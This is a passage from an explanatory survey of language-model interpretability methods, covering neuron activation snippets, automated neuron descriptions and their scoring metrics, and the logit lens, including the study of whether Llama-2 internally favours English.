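The difference between lower and upper layers is better supported, because Geva and colleagues tested it without human labels. They took 1,600 neurons, 100 from each layer, and removed either the first, the last or a random token from each neuron's top 50 examples. Removing the last token reduced the activation more than removing the first, but had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This is consistent with the labels. A neuron that detects the word "substitutes" should stop firing when that word is removed from the end of a prefix, but a neuron that detects passages about television should be less affected, because removing one word rarely changes the topic.

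At a typical position, between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer were active, so an average neuron fired at ten million or more positions in the training text. The 25 prefixes that the students saw for such a neuron covered at most one in 400,000 of those positions. Geva and colleagues also compared the word that follows a neuron's top prefix with the word that the neuron's output vector promotes most, and found some agreement in the upper layers.

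### Neurons with two signs, or four

In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, activations were never negative, so one list of snippets per neuron was enough. Llama's gated neurons can also fire strongly in the negative direction, so Choi and colleagues collected two lists for every neuron, one for each sign. One of their neurons has its most negative activations on passages about the Pacific Northwest, including places such as Portland and Puget Sound. The passages with its most positive activations include mentions of the eastern Sierra and the east coast. A program that kept only the highest activations would miss the Pacific Northwest passages.

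The positive and negative lists need not be related, as Shabalin and Piotrowski explain. If x is the hidden state, g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x, then the activation is SiLU(g) × u, which is close to g × u when g is large. In that case, the activation is strongly positive when x points along both w_gate and w_in, and strongly negative when x points along w_gate but against w_in. If g and u are of similar size, the positive list contains hidden states near the direction w_gate + w_in, and the negative list contains those near w_gate − w_in. In the models they examined, w_gate and w_in are nearly perpendicular, and so are these two directions. In Gemma 3 4B, strong positive and strong negative activations were about equally common, and g was rarely negative in most neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features.

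*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) goes further and separates all four combinations of the signs of g and u. When both are negative, the activation is positive, as it is when both are positive, but it is small because SiLU never goes below about −0.28. A list of the highest activations will rarely include such cases, even if the neuron does something quite different in them.

GLUScope, the tool they built, keeps the 16 strongest examples for each combination and counts how often each one occurs. They ran it on OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, in the five-day run mentioned above. One of their examples is neuron 9,634 in the last layer. Its output vector points towards the token "again", while both of its input vectors point away from it. This table shows the activation for sample values of g and u, and the pattern they found in the neuron's strongest examples of each kind:

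| g | u | Activation | Pattern in the neuron's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.52 | None that is obvious |
| 2 | −2 | −3.52 | An adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" usually comes next |
| −2 | 2 | −0.48 | None that is obvious |
| −2 | −2 | 0.48 | "Again" is often a plausible next word |

Gerstner and Schütze expected g and u to have the same sign most of the time, because the neuron's two input weight vectors are similar. But g was positive and u negative in 67.7 percent of cases. Both were negative in only 17.3 percent, and these cases contained the clearest pattern. In them, the hidden state already points towards "again", for example after "once". The product of g and u is then positive, and the neuron raises the score of "again" a little more. These activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes were 3.48 and −5.12, so a program that saved only the extremes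 would have missed them.

This is one selected neuron, and its weights had already indicated what to look for. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that g is rarely negative, which suggests that two lists are enough for most strong activations. It is unknown how often the other two lists contain a clear pattern, and finding out would require scoring them across many neurons.

### Public neuron browsers

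Most people who use snippets don't collect their own. Neuroscope, a website Neel Nanda released in 2022, shows the 20 texts that most activate each neuron in a range of small models, with a page for each neuron. It let anyone with a web browser use the method, but Gerstner and Schütze note that it has not kept up with newer models.

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using OpenAI's code and data from OpenAI and Neuroscope. It later became a large platform for features from sparse autoencoders, and in February 2026 Gerstner and Schütze described it as not really designed for neurons. By November, Neuronpedia offered 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations contributed by users. GLUScope's website shows only a few selected neurons, but users can make a page for any other OLMo neuron from the stored data in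 under a minute, without rerunning the model on the corpus.

A neuron's stored snippets can suggest what it responds to, but they are a poor test of that guess. If most of the fiction in a corpus is romance, a neuron that responds to all fiction will look like a neuron for romance novels. To tell the difference, a researcher has to run new text through the model, such as a passage from a detective story, and see whether the neuron fires. Deleting words from a snippet or replacing them with synonyms can also show which parts the neuron responds to.

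### Finding neurons from the weights

Some neurons respond to the general character of a text, which makes their snippets hard to interpret. Such a neuron may fire on "the" because of words scattered over the previous few hundred tokens. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found neurons of this kind in the first layer of GPT-2 Small by calculating from the weights which surrounding words would activate them.

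The calculation depends on how attention works. An attention head at the current position takes a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens. The weight on the token at position i is approximately

pos_i × content(x_i) / Σ_j pos_j × content(x_j)

where pos_i depends on how far back the token is, and content(x_i) depends on which token it is. Both come from the model's weights. The difficulty is the denominator, which depends on every token in the text, so the effect of one word seems to depend on all the others.

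Gibson noticed that for some heads the denominator hardly changes. Six heads in the first layer spread their attention widely over the preceding text and are not very sensitive to which tokens it contains. Their denominators are averages over many tokens, and such averages tend to be stable, just as the share of heads in a thousand coin tosses is always close to half. Gibson therefore measured the denominators on a single "calibration text" and treated them as constants. The combined effect of the six heads on a neuron then becomes a simple sum over the tokens in the text:

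effect on neuron j ≈ Σ_i pos_i × c_j(x_i)

Here c_j(x_i) is a fixed score for how strongly token x_i raises or lowers neuron j's activation when it appears in the surrounding text. Gibson calculated this score for every token in the vocabulary and kept neurons for which at least 20 tokens had a large effect, setting the threshold for a large effect so that at least 100 neurons passed.

Neuron 704, the clearest example, distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that push it up most include "UK", "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "BBC", and those that push it down include "color", "favor", "defense" and "Texas". The top tokens also include fragments such as "recogn" and "emphas", which make sense as the beginnings of words spelled with "-ise". The calibration text only supplies the denominators, so it doesn't need to contain any of these words or activate the neuron. The method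 therefore doesn't miss rare patterns just because a corpus lacks them.

The method relies on several approximations. Replacing the true attention weights with the formula above typically moves about 5 percent of a head's attention to the wrong positions. Gibson also fixed the current token as "the" and the position as the middle of the longest text the model can process. Two of the six heads have quite different denominators on programming code, which has an unusual share of common function words, so the scores are less reliable for code. The scores also leave out the other heads and the current token, which influence whether a neuron fires. In later layers, attention operates on hidden states that mix information from many tokens, so a fixed score for each word in the vocabulary would not be enough.

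## Turning snippets into written descriptions and scoring them

In May 2023 OpenAI put its proposal for automatic snippet reading into practice. It used GPT-4, its best model at the time, to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 can write a plausible sentence about almost any set of snippets, so the hard part is checking whether the sentence is true of the neuron. OpenAI proposed a score that a program can compute without human help, and researchers have argued about such scores ever since.

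### Explain, simulate, score

The loop involves three models: the one under study, an explainer and a simulator. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, summarise how Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI ran it:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation on every token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
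3. Give another instance of GPT-4 the description and some text, but not the activations, and have it predict the activation on every token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The activations in the prompts are whole numbers from 0 to 10. The simulator assigns a probability to each of these numbers, and the program takes the weighted average as the prediction. If the simulator puts half its probability on 6 and half on 8, the prediction is 7.

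The correlation in step 4, called the simulation score, is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. The sums run over all tokens of all the scoring texts. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means no linear relation.

Suppose a neuron fires strongly on "Sunday" and weakly on "Monday". Here are the predictions that a simulator might make from three descriptions, with the resulting scores:

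| | Shops | close | on | Sunday | and | Monday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 | |
| "Days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.85 |
| "Weekend days" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
| "Short function words" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −0.43 |

"Weekend days" gets the highest score although the neuron also fires on Monday. Correlation gives most weight to the strongest activations, so missing a weak one lowers the score only slightly. Doubling every prediction would not change any score, because correlation measures only how well the pattern of predictions matches the pattern of activations.

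For each neuron, OpenAI computed the score on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. It included the top excerpts because strong activations are rare. If one excerpt in a thousand has a strong activation, ten random excerpts will include none about 99 percent of the time, leaving almost nothing to predict.

A good correlation doesn't guarantee that the simulated activations would do the same work inside the model. To check this, OpenAI put the simulator's predictions in place of the neuron's real activations and measured how much GPT-2 XL's next-token probabilities changed. The ablation score is

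1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

This score is 1 if replacing the neuron's real activations with those predicted from the description changes nothing, and 0 if the description is no more useful than knowing the neuron's average activation. Calculating it takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation between predicted and real activations, which it found was a reasonable proxy. OpenAI also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case some predicted activations in a way that only a language model could follow.

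### The first scores were low

OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about a third of one percent of the total. Choi and colleagues report that the average score was 0.151. Scores tended to fall from the early layers to the later ones. They were also lower in larger models, perhaps because later layers are harder to explain. For comparison, OpenAI had contractors write descriptions, which were better than GPT-4's.

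A low score can mean that GPT-4 described the neuron badly or that no short description would fit it, and there is evidence for both. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activations on them, so some of the first descriptions were poor. But OpenAI also searched for mixtures of neurons that were easy to describe. In layer 10 these averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. The comparison favours the mixtures because the search adjusted them to raise this score, but it shows that the explainer and simulator could do well when there was something simple to describe.

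### Best of 25

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, got much higher scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by having the explainer write many descriptions of each neuron and keeping the best. Descriptions of the same neuron can vary a lot in quality. For a neuron in one of the last layers, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a description that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

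A large prompted simulator would have been too slow to score dozens of candidate descriptions for each neuron, so the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama to predict activations directly. They trained a first version on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to pick the best description for each of 2,000 new neurons, and trained a second version on those descriptions.

They then used distillation, which means training one model on another's best output. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 descriptions for each sign of 2,000 neurons, and the team fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts to match the tuned model's results from 50. The tuned model wrote 25 descriptions for each sign of every neuron in Llama, and the team used the simulator to choose among them. This cost about $21,000, or less than five cents a neuron.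 Finally, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the chosen descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini. The published database still contains GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, which were quicker to produce with the equipment available.

One of the researchers also described 100 random neurons by hand, spending about 3.6 minutes on each. On held-out excerpts, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The researcher could see the simulator's score and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron, while the pipeline had 25 attempts. The pipeline therefore outscored a person working quickly, which is enough to make it useful, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini understands snippets better than a person does.

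The scores depended more on the simulator than on the author of the descriptions. When Choi and colleagues rescored the same descriptions with a larger Llama that they had prompted but not fine-tuned, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. They acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught their simulator links between wording and activation that a human reader would not see. They also used different scoring excerpts from OpenAI's, with 20 top excerpts to 5 random ones. The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 therefore does not show that the descriptions became four times better.

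In Llama, scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the decline with depth that OpenAI found isn't a general rule. In some layers, the distribution of scores had two peaks, one for neurons that the pipeline described well and one for neurons that it described badly.

### When the best descriptions fail

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions. They counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and sampled 300 of them. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on every text that fits the description and on no others.

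The researchers measured the precision and recall of each description. For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. Precision is the share of these examples on which the neuron fired, and it averaged 0.64. For recall, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fit the description. Recall is the share that did, and it averaged 0.50. One neuron, labelled as detecting days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

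A description with a correlation above 0.8 can still be wrong, as a simple example from Huang and colleagues shows. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score can reveal the error only if "2001" appears in one of the scoring excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts will include it about 0.5 percent of the time, so the description will nearly always score 1 with a perfect simulator. Deliberately testing the neuron on both years would reveal the error.

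The two tests also treat weak activations differently. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response counted as much as a strong one. Faint responses have little effect on correlation, as the Monday example shows. Some of the recall errors may therefore be weak activations that few people would want a short description to cover. The precision errors are harder to dismiss, because the activation was zero or negative on a text that fit the description.

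Among these 300 neurons, all of which had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the score did not help predict which descriptions would do better on this test. The correlation between simulation score and F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was −0.1. The two could still be related over the full range of scores.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in their descriptions. A model given "The year after 2000 is" should continue with 2001. If certain neurons represent the year, then copying their activations from this prompt into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024. They ran similar tests on number comparison, unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities. In each test, they swapped the activations of the neurons whose descriptions scored highest for the relevant concept, and compared the effect with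 swapping those of random neurons from the same layer.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than random ones, though those described as responding to numbers had somewhat more. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens in the test prompts had much larger effects. The layers therefore did contain neurons that mattered, but the descriptions were poor at identifying them. None of the tasks revealed a neuron that could change the answer on its own.

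This last part is a demanding test. OpenAI's descriptions cover only what makes a neuron fire, and a neuron could detect years reliably without being the one the model uses to add 1. Redundancy, as with the "an" neurons in Llama, may also have hidden some single-neuron effects. But anyone who used the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit would have been relying on a link between a neuron's description and its effect on the model's output, and that link was mostly absent in these experiments.

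Vague wording was also a problem. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and two readers could reasonably disagree about whether a neuron for "pizza and related food items" fires on mozzarella or lasagne. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by writing descriptions in a structured language with fixed building blocks, but readers have to learn the language.

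### Scores that catch a bad description

By late 2025 there were many alternatives to the simulation score. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) sorts them into five families: predicting activations, checking which inputs fit the description, intervening on outputs, comparing the wording with a known answer, and asking people. Simulation was still the most common method, with eleven studies in the survey's table, and *NeuronScope* (2026) also used it. Feldhus and Kopf note that simulation relies on a second opaque model, so a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns.

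*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 metrics in a more useful way, by checking whether each metric's score falls when a description gets worse. In the paper's example, a neuron that fires on pets is tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table shows precision, recall and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

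| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at a neuron's top snippets and asks whether a description fits them is measuring recall, and will accept descriptions that are far too broad. If the neuron fires on pets, for example, "animal" fits the snippets as well as "pet" does. Measuring precision would rule out "animal", but it wouldn't distinguish "pet" from "dog", which is too narrow.

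Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics by starting with correct labels marking which inputs contain a concept. They either removed half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added an equal number of false ones, to imitate one that is too broad. A good metric's score should fall in both cases. Only five metrics passed: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds.

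Ordinary correlation passed, but the same formula failed on a mix of top and random excerpts, which is how OpenAI used it. Adding false labels lowered ordinary correlation for 99.9 percent of the real neurons tested, but lowered the top-and-random version for only 60 percent. As in the "2001" example, this is because the neuron fires strongly in half of the sample, and the random half is too small to contain many near misses.

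The obvious remedy is to sample text at random, but this takes a lot of computation. If a neuron fires strongly in one excerpt out of 10,000, a random sample needs about 50,000 excerpts to include five such cases, and a language model has to judge them all. Writing the near misses deliberately, as Huang and colleagues did, takes less computation, but generated examples have their own bias. If the description of the pet neuron is "dog", every generated text will be about dogs, the neuron will fire on all of them, and the test won't reveal that it also fires on cats.

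*FADE* (2025) therefore combines four measurements. Clarity measures whether text written from the description activates the neuron. Responsiveness and purity use natural text that a model has rated for how well it fits the description. Purity measures how well the description separates texts that activate the neuron from texts that don't. Faithfulness measures whether the concept appears in the model's output when the neuron's activation is changed during writing. A description that is too narrow may score well on clarity but poorly on purity, so combining the measurements catches errors that any one could miss. Avrahamy and colleagues have a judge model choose the better of two descriptions for a text that activates the neuron, rather than give each description an absolute score.

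### Cheaper tests and how stable they are

Work on sparse autoencoders, which can have millions of features, mostly uses two cheaper tests from EleutherAI, an open research group. In detection, a language model reads a description and several passages and says which passages should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), EleutherAI's system costs about 150 times less than simulation. The lower cost lets researchers test more examples, including some with weak or moderate activations.

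van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked whether such scores stay the same when only incidental details of the test change. They worked with autoencoder features in two language models. For simulation, taking a different random draw of examples from the same corpus reshuffled the features almost completely, and the ten best features on one draw were no more likely than chance to be among the ten best on another. The averages hardly moved, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal the problem. Simulation scores did hold up well when the researchers merely paraphrased the descriptions. Fuzzing scores didn't, which is a bad sign for a test of meaning.

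Detection was the most stable of the four metrics in the study, but a stable metric can still be inaccurate. Van der Ben and colleagues' version of detection compares top-activating passages with random ones, so it will often miss an overly broad description for the same reason that simulation does.

These results make a single neuron's score less informative than it looks, because a difference of 0.1 between two neurons' scores may come from the excerpts the program happened to pick. Averages over thousands of neurons are more reliable, as long as everything else in the comparison stays the same.

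### High scores without reading the description

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran an even simpler check by scoring a rule that does not use the description. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five top excerpts first, and the rule predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else. On 400 neurons, its average correlation was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 had no access to this ordering, so its scores did not benefit from it. The rule's score shows how much correlation can come from telling excerpts apart, without identifying which tokens matter.

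Chen separates the two sources with an exact formula:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. The number η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for simulated activations. A simulator that predicted an excerpt's true average for every token in it would have r_w = 0, r_b = 1 and η̂ = 1, and would score η. For these 400 neurons η averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. Reporting r_w separately would show whether a description predicts which tokens within an excerpt activate the neuron.

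The descriptions still carry some information about their neurons. When Chen used a newer commercial model, Jev, as the simulator on the same neurons, the average score was 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 with the descriptions shuffled among neurons. This control is easy to run and helps in interpreting a low score.

Fuzzing had a similar leak. In Neuronpedia's stored tests for one GPT-2 autoencoder, passages that did not activate the feature had more marks than passages that did. A rule that ignored the descriptions and only counted marks, given the number in the non-activating passages, reached 96.9 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of passage). The language models that had read the descriptions reached 83.8 percent, which is less impressive given that the rule beat them. When Chen equalised the marks, the accuracy of the one original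 scorer that could be rerun stayed almost the same, so that model had apparently not been using the number of marks. Chen also found no proof that published rankings were wrong.

### Random models with describable features

A description can also be accurate when there is nothing interesting to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of the open Pythia language models with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting hidden states, had Llama-3.1-70B describe the features, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with partly random weights also came close to fully trained ones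 on other standard metrics.

Descriptions of a random network's features can still be correct. The network gives the same token the same starting vector every time, so some features will respond to one particular word, and a description that names that word will fit. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, scores fell almost to chance. The fuzzing test worked as intended, since it checks whether a description fits and wasn't designed to show that the model had learned anything.

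To distinguish the trained models from the random ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract things than single words, but it stayed low in the random models. Their experiments used autoencoder features, but the same control would work for neurons. One could run the whole pipeline on a copy of the model with random weights and count how many of its neurons also get good descriptions.

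## The logit lens: reading hidden states as predictions

Snippets and written descriptions start from the text that makes a neuron fire, while the logit lens starts from the vocabulary. It treats the hidden state from some layer of a model as if it were the final one, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and converting the result to next-token probabilities. These probabilities describe the whole hidden state, to which every earlier neuron and attention head has contributed, but the same multiplication also works on a single neuron's weights.

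### The calculation

For layer l the formula is

P_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l at one position in the text, and W_U is the unembedding matrix (U above). The function norm is the normalisation the model applies just before its last multiplication. The lens includes it because training fitted W_U to normalised vectors. The multiplication and softmax are the same as at the end of the model.

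Suppose a tiny model is completing "The capital of France is". Its hidden states have three entries, and its vocabulary has four tokens. After layer 1, the hidden state is (5, 1, 1). Its root mean square is 3, so if we ignore the learned multipliers, normalisation gives (1.67, 0.33, 0.33). Layer 2 then adds (−4, 4, 6), which makes the hidden state (1, 5, 7). The root mean square is now 5, so the normalised vector is (0.2, 1, 1.4).

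To get a token's logit, one multiplies the token's vector by the normalised hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the results. For "Paris" after layer 2, the logit is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1.4 = 3.8.

| Token | Its vector in W_U | Logit after layer 1 | Probability | Logit after layer 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 0, 0) | 3.33 | 70% | 0.4 | 3% |
| a | (1, 1, 0) | 2.00 | 18% | 1.2 | 6% |
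| Paris | (0, 1, 2) | 1.00 | 7% | 3.8 | 79% |
| London | (0, 2, 0) | 0.67 | 5% | 2.0 | 13% |

The top token changes from "the" to "Paris". Normalisation affects how confident the prediction looks. Without it, the logits after layer 2 would be five times as large, and "Paris" would get a probability of 99.99 percent.

At the last layer, the lens gives exactly the model's real output, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks for this match on every prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that applying the lens at an earlier layer amounts to setting everything the later layers add to zero. A reading at layer 10 is therefore the prediction the model would make if the layers after it added nothing. Each reading also covers only one token, so a researcher looking for a word that spans several tokens usually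 has to use the score of the first one.

### GPT-2 in August 2020

The name and most of the early observations come from a blog post by nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*. A reader later pointed out that a paper on BERT had used essentially the same technique a few months before. nostalgebraist ran the abstract of the GPT-3 paper through the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and printed the top token at each position for every second layer.

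The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, often with the right part of speech or register, and still later layers gave better guesses, although not every position showed all of these stages. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers predicted "oreceptor", and the model's final prediction was "oregressive". After "model with 175", the middle layers predicted "million", the model's final prediction was a comma, and the real text continued with "billion".

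A layer's top token doesn't show whether the model's eventual answer may already be in second place, so nostalgebraist also plotted the rank each layer gave to the model's final top token. In most cases, that token was already near the top by the middle of the network, even if the leading candidates were still in the wrong order.

A third set of plots compared whole distributions using the KL divergence,

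KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log₂(P(t) / Q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under P. In the example above, the divergence of layer 1 from the final prediction, with the final prediction as P, is 2.7 bits.

The post's boldest claim, based on these plots, is that GPT-2 discards its inputs immediately and works in terms of predictions from then on. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so before the first layer the lens gives the input token. After one layer, the lens's output was already closer to the final prediction than to the input, and it moved smoothly toward the final prediction over the remaining layers.

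One of nostalgebraist's examples is hard to fit into this account. The prompt was a sentence about one meaning of the word "plasma", followed by "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranks it near the top only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of this rare word to copy it, yet the lens hardly showed the word in earlier layers.

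Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, found a problem with the plots. Swapping P and Q changes the KL divergence, so it is not a distance. In the example, the swap raises it from 2.7 to 3.3 bits. The change is much larger when one distribution puts nearly all its probability on a single token, as the reading before the first layer does. That distribution gives almost no probability to the tokens in the final prediction, so dividing by its probabilities produces very large numbers, whatever the first layer does to the input.

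nostalgebraist then added plots that used the input as P. The jump after the first layer was still there, but it was far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000. The first "plasma" in the example stayed strikingly high. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve surprising tokens so that later ones can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract were not preserved in the same way. The corrected claim is therefore that the input stops being the leading candidate at once, which is much weaker than saying the model throws it away.

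The idea that later layers revise early guesses has held up better. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) measured this revision in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, using a lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, and the model had replaced almost 80 percent of those guesses by the final layer.

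### Why it works, and why it might not

Training fits W_U only to the final hidden state, yet the matrix gives sensible results when applied 20 layers earlier. nostalgebraist offers two reasons. The first is that, with residual connections, each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a direction that means "Paris" at one layer will tend to mean the same at the next unless there is a reason for it to change.

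The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Very roughly, a change of size 10 in a single layer adds 10² = 100 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 1 add only 10 in total. The penalty therefore favours moving gradually from input to output, so a state most of the way there will look similar to the final one.

Neither reason guarantees a correct reading. Suppose that layer 1 in the example also shifted the entries of its output one place to the left, turning (5, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 5), and that layer 2 shifted them back before its usual computation. This shift is a rotation of the three-dimensional space. The model would make the same prediction for every text, but after layer 1 the lens would give "Paris" 87 percent instead of 7 percent. A researcher could not tell from the numbers that this reading was wrong.

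A transformer can do this despite its residual connections, since layer 1 only has to add (−4, 0, 4) to its normal output, but there is little reason for this to happen. Still, something like a partial rotation seems to happen in the middle of real models. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) follows a model as it completes the line about "the best of times" with "worst". The plain lens shows the preparation for this word only in layers 9 to 11, and its output for earlier layers looks like noise. A lens with a trained correction shows the preparation six layers earlier.

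### Does Llama-2 work in English?

The best-known use of the lens tests whether a model trained mostly on English text also works in English when the prompt contains none. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, an older family of models from Meta whose training text was 89.7 percent English and 0.13 percent Chinese.

Assigning tokens to languages was difficult because some, such as "an", are common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation, and found 139. They then wrote prompts with only one sensible answer. In the translation task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word such as "fleur", and had to continue with "花". In the other two tasks, it had to repeat a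 Chinese word or fill in a word missing from a Chinese sentence. At each layer, the researchers recorded the lens's probabilities for "花" and "flower" at the last position of the prompt.

In the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply. It then fell while that of "花" slowly rose, and "花" became the more likely word in the last few layers. The pattern was the same in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and for both translation and filling in missing words. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together. In German, French and Russian, the English word's probability rose first even in the repetition task.

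Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each hidden state the lens could pick up. They took the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and each token's vector, squared it, and averaged over the vocabulary. They divided this by the same average for pairs of token vectors, took the square root, and called the result token energy. When it is low, the hidden state is close to perpendicular to most token vectors, and most of its content barely affects the logits. These are the results for translation into Chinese in the largest model:

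| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. With 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, so at 14 bits the lens gives almost every token a similar probability.

In layers 41 to 70 of Llama-2 (the second row of the table), the lens strongly favours English words, but most of the hidden state points in directions that have little to do with any token. For this reason, Wendler and colleagues reject the idea that the model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back. They suggest that these layers represent concepts, and that the vector for a concept lies somewhat closer to the English word for it because the model saw so much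 English in training.

The softmax can turn a small difference in logits into a large difference in probability. If the vector for the idea of a flower gives "flower" a logit of 5 and "花" a logit of 3, the English word gets 7.4 times the probability of the Chinese one, yet the hidden state could be equally useful for producing either word. The choice of words may also have affected the result. The English phase seemed weaker where the language had its own tokens, and the share of words that were single tokens was 100 percent for Chinese, 55 percent for French, 43 percent for German and 13 percent for Russian.

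Later work strengthened the objection by examining the same hidden states in other ways. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, fitted a statistical model to each language's hidden states at each layer, then checked which language's typical region a new hidden state fell into. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, this method mostly identified the language of the question, while the plain logit lens gave considerably more weight to English. The gap was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In translation, English was also a weaker competitor in Aya-23 and Apertus than in the less multilingual Llama-2.

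Bayazit and colleagues do not say which method is right. Their alternative is probably biased towards the language of the prompt, because they derived each language's region from text in that language. Trained corrections to the lens don't show which method is right either. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) got "London" from a hidden state when they fitted the correction to English text, and "伦敦" from the same state when they fitted it to Chinese text.

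### Moving hidden states between prompts

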